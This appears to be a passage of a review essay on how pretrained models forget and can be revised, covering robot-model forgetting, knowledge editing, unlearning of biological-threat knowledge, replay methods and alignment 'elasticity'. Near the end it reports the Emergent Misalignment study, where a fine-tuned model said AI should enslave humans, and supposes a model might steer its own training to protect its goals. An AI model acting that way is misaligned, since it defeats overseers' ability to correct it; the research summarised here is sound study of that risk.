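Huihan Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, tested whether pretraining helps robots learn one skill after another. They used Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, two models with about 3 billion weights each that turn images and an instruction into movements. Developers had pretrained both on images, text and robot demonstrations. For comparison, the team trained three small models with 15 million to 26 million weights, mostly from scratch.

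The team trained each model on four sets of ten simulated tasks, such as putting ketchup in a basket or turning on a stove, one task at a time within each set. They measured how far the success rate on each task fell after the model learned later ones. With replay of 1,000 stored moments per task, about 20% of the data, GR00T's success rate fell by 2.7 percentage points on average and Pi0's rose by 1.6. The small models' rates fell by 13 to 25 points.

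With only 2% of the data available for replay, the large models lost 12 and 18 points on three of the sets, while the small ones lost 46 to 52. On the fourth and most varied set, GR00T, one of the large models, lost 53 points. Without any replay, both large models forgot most of what they had learned. On the grocery tasks, Pi0 lost 70 points and GR00T lost 75. Pretraining made a small amount of replay much more effective, but did not remove the need for it.

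Part of the contrast may come from how the team trained the models. GR00T's vision and language components stayed frozen, and Pi0 learned partly through adapters, while the small models could change nearly all their weights. Comparing versions of Pi0 with different starting weights is a better test. With 20% replay, neither the fully pretrained version nor the one trained from scratch forgot, but the pretrained version succeeded at new tasks 86% of the time, compared with only 66% for the other. Low forgetting is a good sign only if the model also learns well, because a model that learns little has little to forget. When the team cut the replay data, the pretrained versions forgot less than the one trained from scratch.

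Unlike in the image experiments, size mattered even without pretraining. Among versions of Pi0 trained from scratch, the smallest lost 11 points and the largest gained 5. These models used replay, which may have let the larger ones use their extra capacity.

Liu and colleagues then retrained models on tasks the models had apparently forgotten. Pi0 regained its earlier peak performance in 6% to 11% of the original training time. A small model took longer than its original training on three of the four sets and a third as long on the fourth. Pi0 had evidently kept much of what it needed for the tasks, even though it could no longer perform them.

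### When larger language models lost more

In an earlier study of language models, *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) found the opposite effect of size. They fine-tuned BLOOMZ models of four sizes on five tasks in a row: simplifying text, replying with empathy, writing questions, explaining how sentences relate, and writing headlines. Each task had 100,000 examples. After each task, they tested the models' general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension.

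Scores on general knowledge fell by an average of 9.5% of their starting value in the smallest model and 18.4% in the largest. The largest model lost more because it had started higher. All four models ended close to 25%, which is what guessing would score on this test, since each question has four options.

The reading test also has four options, but the models stayed above chance on it. The last column below shows how much of each model's original lead over chance remained at the end. The smallest model's lead fell from 11.8 points to 2.3, so it kept 19%.

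| Weights | Knowledge before and after | Reading before and after | Share of reading lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2% → 23.8% | 36.8% → 27.3% | 19% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7% → 24.5% | 42.7% → 30.1% | 29% |
| 3 billion | 30.0% → 24.3% | 48.3% → 31.4% | 27% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1% → 25.6% | 48.8% → 33.1% | 34% |

By this measure, the largest model kept the most, and it finished ahead of the smallest in all three areas. But its size was poor protection, since it lost two thirds of its lead in reading after five fairly ordinary tasks.

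The learning rate may also have contributed. Luo, Yang and colleagues used the same rate for every size of BLOOMZ, though larger models often need lower rates. Ramasesh and colleagues tried several rates and compared each network's best trade-off between the old task and the new one, which is a fairer test of size. The BLOOMZ study also trained on only one narrow task at each stage.

Earlier training on varied instructions seems to help protect old abilities. Luo, Yang and colleagues trained two models on the same five tasks: LLaMA, a base model with 7 billion weights, and Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that other researchers had already fine-tuned on 52,000 varied instructions. Reasoning scores fell by an average of 31% for LLaMA and 8% for Alpaca.

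More recent models mostly forget less as they get larger. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) used 12 public benchmarks to compare almost 30 pairs of models before and after a stage of training. It counted the questions that a model answered correctly before the stage and incorrectly after it, because an average can hide losses. If 12% of a model's answers go from right to wrong and another 12% go from wrong to right, its average score stays the same.

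Some of those changes are due to chance. On a test with four options, a model that gets 30% of questions wrong has probably guessed the right answer to another 10%. If it again gets 30% wrong after training, about 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of questions will go from right to wrong by chance. Harmon and colleagues would subtract this 3% and report forgetting of 9%.

One study found low to moderate forgetting after instruction tuning, with larger losses on culture and general knowledge. Further pretraining on code or mathematics also caused low to moderate forgetting, and in both cases larger models forgot somewhat less. Training instruction-tuned models on a small set of worked reasoning examples caused very little forgetting. With large reasoning datasets, the results depended more on the data. Models trained on a broad mixture forgot relatively little, while those trained narrowly on code forgot a lot.

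### Forgotten or only unexpressed

Some of the apparent forgetting in these tests is a failure to use knowledge the model still has. Harmon and colleagues found that a model specialised for code might answer a question about a US president by writing a program that contained the answer, which the scoring software could not easily extract. Other models ignored the instruction to reply with a letter.

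Luo, Lee and colleagues measured the two kinds of loss separately in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026). They pretrained a small model on passages in English and French, then fine-tuned it only on English. The model almost stopped producing French well before 100 training steps, but its internal representations could still distinguish sensible French sentences from shuffled ones until after that point. When the team reintroduced French early, the model recovered it at once. After the representations had decayed, it relearned French much less readily.

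They studied the causes in an artificial language with known grammar rules, fine-tuning a model on data that left out half of them. The model soon stopped using the missing rules, but it could still interpret them in its input for many times longer. Fine-tuning consistently trained the model not to use those rules, while its representations of them seemed to decay because of random noise in the updates.

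This difference makes the learning rate especially important. With the training algorithm they used, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η, so a steady push moves it a distance d in about d/η steps. Random pushes partly cancel and move it only about η√t in t steps, so covering the same distance takes about (d/η)² steps.

Lowering the learning rate gives developers much more time to change a model's behaviour before its representations decay. For example, if the behaviour changes after 100 steps at one rate and the representations decay after 10,000, then at a tenth of that rate the behaviour would change after 1,000 steps and the representations would decay after a million. Experiments at three learning rates fitted this pattern.

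The clearest results come from small models. Fine-tuning in these experiments removed material but added nothing that contradicted it. Luo, Lee and colleagues also tried two public coding models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights, and saw a similar separation only in some cases.

When the goal is to keep old abilities, unexpressed knowledge is much better than lost knowledge, because brief retraining can restore the ability, as it did for Pi0. But users cannot rely on the ability until someone notices the problem and retrains the model on suitable data. The persistence of unexpressed knowledge is also a disadvantage when a revision is meant to remove something the model has learned.

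### A few planned stages and thousands of updates

Harmon and colleagues' results support Lampinen's argument from the training sequence, at least for the stages developers use. Most of these stages did only low to moderate damage, much less than earlier research on forgetting would suggest. This is strong evidence that training a pretrained model on something new doesn't necessarily ruin it.

But developers choose those stages carefully. They can ease the transition from one kind of data to the next, limit how far the model drifts, test the results and discard failed runs. Released models are the ones developers kept. The BLOOMZ experiment trained on five narrow tasks without these precautions, and its results were far worse.

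A successful sequence also shows only that the final model is useful. Developers do not need it to keep everything the base model could do, and they can accept losses that their tests do not measure. A successful sequence does not show that the model can still learn a lot of new material, either. Harmon and colleagues think many gains from post-training come from making better use of what pretraining already taught.

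Small losses could add up if a model is revised often. If every update destroyed 0.1% of what remained, six updates would leave 99.4% of the original abilities, while 1,000 would leave 37%. Losses may not build up this way, since later training can restore earlier abilities, and developers could combine many small changes into one update. But we can't tell from the sequence of six training stages which of these would happen, and the longest sequence in these studies of pretrained models, one of Mehta and colleagues' image tests, had only 20 tasks.

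Lampinen's argument is therefore a good one against the claim that revision is impossible. It also suggests that a company could afford to revise a model a few times a year, with old data and thorough testing. It applies much less to a model that learns from every customer every day.

### Using old learning to learn faster

A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. Lampinen thinks language models are weakest at this kind of cumulative learning. Although they have trained on an enormous number of tasks, they cannot necessarily learn a new field as efficiently as that experience should allow. They can often learn a new task from text in the context window, but researchers have no general method for making what they learn this way available in later work.

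The experiments show some of this transfer, but it is uneven. Pretraining clearly helped Pi0 learn new tasks, and when it was trained with replay on the most varied set, learning later tasks raised its success on earlier ones by 7 points. But Harmon and colleagues found that further pretraining on code or mathematics rarely improved a language model's other abilities.

One of the two ways forward Lampinen sees is to combine existing methods, so that a model writes notes, looks them up when needed, and later trains on them to store the lessons in its weights. He suspects that the main obstacle may be practical, since updating weights often, or differently for each user, is expensive and technically difficult. These updates should get cheaper as smaller models become more capable.

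Language models may instead need a more basic change. Their context window holds recent information and their weights hold everything older, with a sharp boundary between the two. Animals have several memory systems whose timescales overlap, from milliseconds to a lifetime. If cumulative learning depends on that overlap, better fine-tuning will not be enough, and developers will have to redesign how models store what they learn. They could still pretrain the new models on human text.

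## Does later training replace what pretraining taught?

A model passes the third test of revisability if it loses any false belief or harmful behaviour that its new training contradicts. Facts are the simpler case because the correct output after training is clearer.

### Rewriting one fact

Knowledge editing directly changes a few of a model's weights so that it outputs a different fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) investigates where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts, and then introduces ROME, a well-known editing method.

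"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" describes an experiment that ran a model three times on sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the correct next word is "Seattle". The first run was normal. The second added noise to the numbers representing the subject, so the model often failed to give the correct answer. The third kept the noise but restored one internal state from the first run, to measure how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect there came from the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

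ROME therefore treats one feed-forward layer as a lookup table, stored in a matrix of weights W. A vector k representing the subject goes in, and a vector v = Wk representing its properties comes out. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method finds a vector v* that would make the model answer "Paris", then changes the matrix so that the subject's vector k* produces it:

W_new = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

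The matrix C describes how strongly ordinary text, here a sample from Wikipedia, uses each input direction. Without C, the formula gives the standard correction from the earlier example with two weights, which set the answer for b = (0.6, 0.8) to 0 but also lowered the answer for a = (1, 0) from 1 to 0.64. Suppose that in ordinary inputs, the average square of the first component is nine times that of the second. ROME's formula then moves the weights mostly in the second direction, from (1, 0) to about (0.94, −0.71). The answer for b is still 0, but the answer for a falls only to 0.94.

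On a standard set of questions, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after a ROME edit. A successor, MEMIT, computes thousands of edits at once and spreads each over several layers. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) used it to make 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The model then answered 96.7% of the edited questions correctly, and 89.7% when they were reworded. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. When the team made the 10,000 edits one after another with ROME, accuracy was 21.0% on the edited questions and 0.9% on the unrelated ones.

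These tests check that the new answer appears and that unrelated answers stay the same, but they do not check other facts whose answers depend on the one that changed.

### A new prime minister

Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023) is an interview with Eric Mitchell, then a doctoral student working on editing methods. His example is updating a model after Rishi Sunak became prime minister of the United Kingdom. The model might name Sunak only when the question is worded a particular way if the edit changes too little, or also name him as prime minister of India if it changes too much. A good edit should also change the answers to questions about the prime minister's wife or children, but Mitchell said his own method, MEND, did not do this very well.

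Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, developed six tests for such consequences. Applied to this edit, they might look like this:

| What the test covers | Example question | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | What office does Rishi Sunak hold? | Changes to prime minister |
| Facts about the new answer | Who is the UK prime minister's wife? | Changes to Sunak's wife |
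| Facts that lead to the edited subject | Who heads the government of the country where Stonehenge stands? | Changes to Sunak |
| Other names for the subject | Who is Britain's prime minister? | Changes to Sunak |
| Other correct answers | Who else has been UK prime minister? | Still includes Margaret Thatcher |
| Other properties of the subject | What is the capital of the UK? | Remains London |

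A complete test would also ask who was prime minister in 2020, because the edit should leave the past alone.

Cohen and colleagues used thousands of facts from Wikidata, a public database, to test the editing methods ROME, MEMIT and MEND on models with up to 20 billion weights. They counted only successful edits and test questions that the model could answer beforehand, so the failures were not just due to missing knowledge. Average accuracy was still only 38% to 66%. Models almost always handled other names for the subject correctly. But on GPT-2, ROME averaged 26.5% on logical consequences of the new fact and about 38% on questions that combined it with another fact.

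Edits to well-known subjects were especially hard to carry through. With ROME, GPT-J got 53.8% of the logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones, probably because it had learned many more related facts about them. This is a real drawback of rich pretraining, since a model that has learned more about a subject has more to revise when something changes. Larger models did better overall, however, so the problem does not simply grow with size.

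In most of these failures, the edit had weakened the old knowledge without replacing it with anything coherent. In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, the model gave the old answer in only 20.5%. In 45% it gave no real answer, for instance by saying the answer was unknown, and in the other 34.5% it produced a wrong name or unrelated text.

When the researchers left the same model's weights alone and put the new fact in a prompt beginning with "Imagine that", it scored on average 29 points higher than with ROME. So LLaMA could already work out many of the consequences, but the edit to its weights didn't make use of that ability. Some newer methods are designed to fix this. For example, ChainEdit, which *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) cites, uses logical rules to carry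 an edit through to related facts.

### Edits under realistic conditions

Edits change even the targeted fact less reliably than early results suggested. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected questions that open models answered wrongly, edited the models to give the right answers, and asked the questions again in the usual way. On a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, while earlier papers had reported about 96%.

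The questions were somewhat harder than those in older tests, but most of the gap came from the change in scoring. When Yang and colleagues applied the older scoring method to answers to their own questions, edits to three models again averaged about 96%.

The older tests usually worded the question exactly as in the edit. They also gave the model the correct beginning of the answer at every step, had it predict only the next token, and gave credit for partly correct answers. Suppose an answer has four tokens, and the model gets each one right 90% of the time when the previous ones are correct. The older tests would give it a score of 90%, but it would produce the whole answer only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time.

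Finally, they cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hid whatever came next. On Llama 3 8B, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4% to 47.8% when the model had to stop by itself. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Another edited model's answer began correctly with "April 1st" but continued that the day ended at noon on April 2nd.

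In such cases the edit did replace the first answer, so the 38.5% average understates how often the new fact reached the weights, but it is still a better guide to what a user would see. Success varied widely between methods. GRACE, which stores corrections in a separate module, succeeded only 1.2% of the time on Llama 2, while a restricted form of fine-tuning called FT-M reached 61.1%.

### Edits that undo earlier edits

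A deployed model needs continual correction, so Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits one after another. Average success fell to about 10%. FT-M did best, at 40.5% across three models, but it ruined most of the models' answers to unrelated questions. ROME and MEMIT succeeded on at most 0.2% of the edits. GRACE left every unrelated answer intact but made only about 2% of the corrections, an extreme case of the conflict between stability and plasticity.

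To see how the failure develops, the team made 100 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B in five batches of 20. The first batch worked well initially, but later batches progressively erased its edits, and each new batch worked less well than the one before. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes the same problem in GPT-J. As MEMIT edits accumulated, they increasingly affected other facts in the model, although the model lost only about a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME.

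MEMIT did best in Yang and colleagues' tests when it made all the edits in a single batch, though no method using batches scored above 30% for 1,000 edits. Its formula suggests why. The calculation balances all the new facts in a batch against one another and against a sample of typical inputs, but includes nothing specifically to protect earlier edits. A developer could collect corrections and apply them together, but the same problem would arise with the next batch.

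These results cover particular methods on models with up to 8 billion weights. They are strong evidence against maintaining a model long-term with direct edits, but weaker evidence about retraining with old data mixed in, which gives a model many examples of how a fact connects to others.

### What should a model believe afterwards?

It can be hard to say what counts as a correct revision. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) treats editing as a case of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. The paper lists twelve unsolved problems, several of which would remain even with a perfect editing method.

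Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are from the same country. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Many ordinary corrections are similar, because learning that something is false often leaves several possibilities open. Some facts only make other claims more or less likely. If a model learns that a newly discovered animal has a backbone, it should change its estimate of whether the animal is venomous, but even experts might disagree about how much.

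A typical edit also has no source. A person who hears that the Space Needle is in London would want to know who said so. Developers want a model to accept their corrections and resist false claims from users, but an edit containing only a question and an answer doesn't distinguish the two. Most editing tests replace true facts with false ones, although earlier research found that inserting a falsehood is easier than correcting a mistake. Yang and colleagues instead corrected errors that the models had made.

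It is also unclear whose belief an edit changes. Pretraining text comes from millions of authors who disagree, and on one view, a language model imitates different authors in different contexts and has no single set of beliefs. If so, an edit made in one context might leave the old belief in place in another. Post-training encourages a model to give truthful, consistent answers. This makes it more reasonable to speak of the model's own beliefs, but nobody knows by how much.

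Hase and colleagues argue that pretraining gives a model no practice at revision. The training data is static, and predicting the next token never requires the model to work out which of its earlier conclusions a new fact undermines. If so, a few more steps of the same kind of training are unlikely to produce a rational revision. But they also mention evidence that language models sometimes learn more during fine-tuning from sources that have proved reliable, so some ability to weigh evidence may already exist.

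To measure the gap, they built a small artificial world in which a correct revision has an exact definition. They took people, places and other subjects from Wikidata and made some properties depend on others, so that where someone studied affects their likely occupation. A statistical model then calculated what a rational learner should believe after each change:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

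Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 90% chance a person attended school A and a 10% chance they attended school B. If 70% of people from A and 10% of people from B become film producers, the chance that this person is a producer is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 64%. If new evidence makes school B 95% likely, the chance that they are a producer falls to 13%. A learner that accepts the new school but still expects the person to be a producer has added a fact without revising the belief that depended on the old one.

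Hase and colleagues trained a language model with 83 million weights on text until it had memorised over 90% of 100,000 facts. They then edited individual facts through a small adapter. The model always gave the new answer for the edited statement. But when other answers depended on the edited fact and should have changed too, the model gave the correct new answer only 1% of the time. It even failed to link the new statement to a sentence saying that statement was true.

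The model was already poor at logic before the edits, and a larger one might do better. The experiment still rules out vague test questions and disputed answers as explanations for the earlier failures.

### When an exception changes the rule

Facts taught in these tests mostly fail to carry over to the statements that depend on them. Exceptions to a general rule tend to have the opposite problem and spread too far. Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, taught language models a broad rule about remainders after division, leaving out one subgroup of numbers. The models often applied the rule to that subgroup too, which was a reasonable guess. The researchers then taught them that the subgroup was an exception, while continuing to show them the earlier examples. The models often changed their answers for numbers that still followed the rule.

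Park and Choi attribute this to the model reusing one internal component for everything it treats as the same kind of case. Suppose the component contributes fully to ordinary cases and at 90% strength to the exceptions. If training changes only this component, lowering the output for the exceptions by 1 requires lowering the component's output by 1/0.9, or about 1.11, which also lowers the output for ordinary cases by 1.11. The model can avoid this only by separating the two groups, for example by building a new component for the exceptions.

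The shared components that let a model generalise from a few examples also make its generalisations hard to narrow. The problem appeared with full fine-tuning, with adapters and with examples in the context window, so it does not depend on whether the weights are updated. Park and Choi measured only the models' answers and have not yet identified the shared components.

### Drifting back towards pretraining

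Developers also want to replace behaviour, such as a readiness to help with harmful requests. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour when later training disturbs them. The paper calls this elasticity, by analogy with a spring.

The argument is based on viewing a language model as a program for compressing data. Storing a token takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives it. This is the standard training loss in different units, so training a model to predict text better also makes it better at compressing that text. Because its capacity is limited, a model that has to compress two datasets does best overall by favouring the larger one.

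Ji and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a small amount of further training worsens a model's compression of each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. Suppose pretraining used a trillion tokens and alignment, the training meant to make the model behave as people want, used 100 million. Pretraining then has 10,000 times as much data. If later training adds 0.0001 bits per token to the compressed size of the pretraining text, it would add roughly 1 bit per token to that of the alignment data. The alignment would degrade badly while the pretrained abilities hardly changed.

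The theorem describes a model that compresses all the data together, but developers train on one dataset after another, and the most recent training can have much more influence than the size of its dataset suggests. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data and leaves out constant factors. The theorem is a reason to expect alignment to be less durable than pretraining, but we can't use it to predict how much alignment a particular model will lose.

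In one experiment, the researchers saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning and trained each to imitate the others. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so a lower value does not necessarily mean the model was being pulled back towards its earlier state.

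The other main experiment is more convincing. The team trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive reviews started out more positive, but became negative faster and ended up more negative. Safety training followed the same pattern. In each case the decline was steep at first and then levelled off, as one would expect if the models were returning to a stable starting point.

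This rebound was stronger in larger models when Ji and colleagues compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights. It was also stronger in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining, although they compared only versions trained on 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens. They acknowledge that they did not test elasticity over the whole course of pretraining and alignment.

Part of the rebound may occur because a model that has become very confident in positive continuations gives negative ones a low probability, so training on them produces large corrections. This simpler explanation would account for a faster fall without any pull towards pretraining, but it explains less well why these models ended up more negative than the others.

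This is compatible with catastrophic overtraining. Springer and colleagues measured how fine-tuning affects pretrained abilities, and Ji and colleagues measured how a second round of fine-tuning affects what the first round taught. A model that changes easily could show both effects. The practical worry for developers is that a later update on a harmless subject could weaken earlier safety training.

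*Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) studied thirteen pairs of models and found that fine-tuned models keep much of the internal mechanism that produced their earlier behaviour, whether fine-tuning improved that behaviour or made it worse.

### Leaving knowledge out or removing it later

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities. It is hard to tell whether unlearning has worked, because a model that fails to answer may still hold the information. If the information returns after a little more training, the model may have kept it or may have learned it quickly from the new data. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a comparable model that never had the knowledge.

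O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained such models in *Deep Ignorance*. The team, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. For some of them, it first removed documents related to biological threats. A simple filter removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, the team used a small classifier to restore harmless documents among those flagged from the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

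O'Brien and colleagues compared these models with an unfiltered one to which they had applied circuit breaking, a leading method for suppressing knowledge after training. Circuit breaking trains adapters to scramble the model's internal processing of unwanted subjects while leaving its processing of other subjects unchanged. The researchers also tested a version with additional adversarial training.

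Before any further training, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well. Both greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, with only minor effects on general abilities. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, while filtering did slightly better when the models could not compare possible answers. The team had to design these tests carefully because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test.

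When training resumed, the filtered models resisted recovering the knowledge through 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Earlier researchers had found that a few hundred steps or fewer consistently undid such safeguards.

Circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when the new training had nothing to do with biology. Unrelated text cannot teach a model about biological threats, so the knowledge must already have been in its weights. The filtered models did not change, because they had no such knowledge to recover. This is the clearest evidence that training after pretraining can hide knowledge without removing it. An ordinary update could therefore bring back knowledge that a developer thought was gone.

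O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace the knowledge with falsehoods by adding inaccurate documents about the subject to the last stage of pretraining. Contradicting knowledge is evidently not a reliable way to erase it, since this did not clearly improve on filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with the subject in general, which helped them guess, and that documents written separately did not produce a coherent false belief.

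The filtered models could still use information on the subject when it appeared in their input. Circuit breaking made this harder, so the two methods complement each other, but none of the defences withstood every test the team tried. The experiments cover only one subject, in models without instruction tuning.

Filtering may also work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other researchers found that removing toxic text from pretraining sometimes made models easier to push into harmful responses after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can remove the small share of documents that teach precise scientific knowledge, while a tendency such as rudeness does not depend on particular facts.

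The main drawback for revision after release is that a developer has to decide what to leave out of the training data before pretraining begins. If a fact becomes dangerous or turns out to be false years later, the only equivalent is to train a new model without it. In this narrow sense, pretraining does foreclose some revision. Developers can still change what the model says, but with current unlearning methods they cannot be confident that the original knowledge is gone.

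### Narrow training with broad effects

Later training can also change far more than anyone intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

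Training on the same answers had no such effect when the requests explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class, so the code alone was not the cause. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly write bad code, and applied it elsewhere. This fits the idea that a pretrained model can imitate many characters and that fine-tuning changes which one it imitates. As in Park and Choi's result, training on a few cases also changed related ones.

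The result means that testing a revised model only on the subject of the revision is not enough. Programming tests would have shown that this model wrote insecure code, but not that it had become hostile in conversation. The result also complicates the comparison of a pretrained model to a spring, because a few thousand examples moved the model's behaviour far from where post-training had left it, in a direction that nobody had trained directly.

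### Could a model influence its own training?

A capable model might also reason about how training will change it. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, so a model that acted on this reasoning, for instance to protect its current goals, could influence what the training changes. A revision might then fail even if the model was capable of learning it.

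## Which ways of updating weights keep general abilities?

A developer who trains a released model on something new wants its answers on that subject to change and its other answers to stay the same. Ordinary fine-tuning works towards only the first goal, because its loss doesn't measure the model's other abilities. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts the remedies by how they combine new learning with old. Some methods train on new and old material together, some limit changes to the weights that old abilities depend on, and some store the new learning in separate weights.

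### Mixing old text with new

Replay, which mixes old training text into the new data, is the most direct remedy for forgetting. A developer who continues pretraining on 100 billion tokens might take 5 billion of them from old text, so that some of the weight updates still come from material the model should keep. If the total number of tokens is fixed, each old token replaces a new one.

The learning rate also matters. A model barely learns anything new at the low rate that pretraining usually ends on, but raising the rate disturbs weights that had settled. In 2024 Adam Ibrahim and colleagues raised the rate, lowered it again over the course of the new data, and replayed some of the old data. The resulting model matched one retrained from scratch on all the old and new data in final loss and average benchmark scores, and took much less computing to train.

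This worked for models with 405 million weights when training moved from English text to either new English text or German, and for a model with 10 billion weights when it moved to new English text. German needed a replay share of 25%, compared with 5% for English, because it differs more from what the model already knew. Ganguli (2026) reports in *TFGN* that the 2025 study *Revisit Replay* recommended 25% to 50% for models with up to 5.7 billion weights and got its worst results with no replay.

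A deployed model would need many such updates. TiC-LM, a benchmark that Apple researchers published in 2025, divides web text from 2013 to 2024 into 114 snapshots and trains a model on them in order. Testing the model on text from different periods shows whether it is out of date or has forgotten older material. With a fixed share of replay and a suitable learning rate schedule, models with 3 billion weights reached about the same loss on general web text as models retrained from scratch, using 2.6 times less computation. Replay was crucial for general web text but mattered less for some specialised subjects.

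These results are strong evidence that repeatedly revising a model is practical for a developer who still has the original data. However, they cover updates on large batches of new text, not corrections based on a few documents.

### Letting forgetting set the share

Developers normally find a good replay share by trying several. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the share during training according to what the model has forgotten.

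Before each update, the method scores twice as many texts as the batch will hold. A new text's score is the model's current loss on it minus the loss of a reference model already specialised in the new subject, which estimates how much the model has left to learn. An old text's score is the current loss minus the loss before the revision began, which measures forgetting. The highest-scoring texts go into the batch, whether they are old or new.

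Suppose the model has a loss of 2.0 on a legal contract and the specialist has a loss of 1.6, so the contract scores 0.4. The model's loss on a chemistry article has risen from 1.4 to 1.5, so the article scores 0.1, and the method picks the contract. Once the model's loss on the contract falls to 1.65, the contract scores only 0.05, and the method picks the chemistry article instead.

Thede and colleagues tested this on Nemotron, a model with 12 billion weights whose pretraining data they could use. On legal text, their method taught the model as much as a fixed replay share of 10% did. Loss on general text rose by 0.071, compared with 0.125 for the fixed share, and scores on tests of general abilities fell by 4.9 points, compared with 6.7. When the model learned German, the replay share was 24%, and most of the replay went to subjects that the model would otherwise have forgotten most.

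The method takes more compute than using a fixed share, because the developer has to train the specialist and then score every candidate text. The remaining drop of 4.9 points is also not trivial. With Qwen models, whose pretraining data is not public, the team replayed Nemotron's data instead. This still reduced the rise in loss on general text, but the advantage over a fixed share was smaller on tests of the models' abilities.

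### Replay without the original data

A language model can generate its own replay data, because pretraining taught it to produce text like its training data. *Forgetting in Language Models* describes a way to use this. Before fine-tuning, the developer freezes a copy of the model and gives it only the marker that opens a text. The copy then generates samples that resemble pretraining documents, such as the title of a medical trial or the first lines of a program. During fine-tuning, a penalty keeps the model's predictions on these samples close to the copy's.

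The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities, q, has moved from another, p:

KL = Σ p log(p/q)

The sum covers all possible outputs. It is 0 when p and q agree, and large when q gives a very low probability to an output that is likely under p.

The researchers tested this on an assistant version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, which learned Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, from about 200,000 examples. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge, and the penalty prevented almost all of this loss. The penalty worked as well with text from Olmo 3's training data as with the model's own samples. But when the researchers used the Olmo text for ordinary next-token training, the model forgot more than it did with no replay, possibly because it was learning a second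 unfamiliar dataset.

Replay cannot help much if a model has no spare capacity. Language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight, so one with 6 million weights holds at most about 3 megabytes. A small model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, but after 17,000 tokens per weight it could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. Llama 3 8B falls between the two, at about 1,900 tokens per weight.

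Narrow valleys in the loss are one possible reason why models become fragile after very long pretraining. Another is that their weights have too little room left for new information. This would be harder to fix, because a developer can change the learning rate but cannot create room without adding weights.

Replay can also reinforce the facts that an update is meant to replace, because old text contains them. Replaying that text unfiltered would, for example, keep training a model to name a company's former chief executive as the current one. A penalty for moving away from the old model's predictions has the same effect wherever those predictions are out of date. Developers can remove outdated passages from the replay data, but only if they know which passages the update contradicts.

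### Training on the model's own answers

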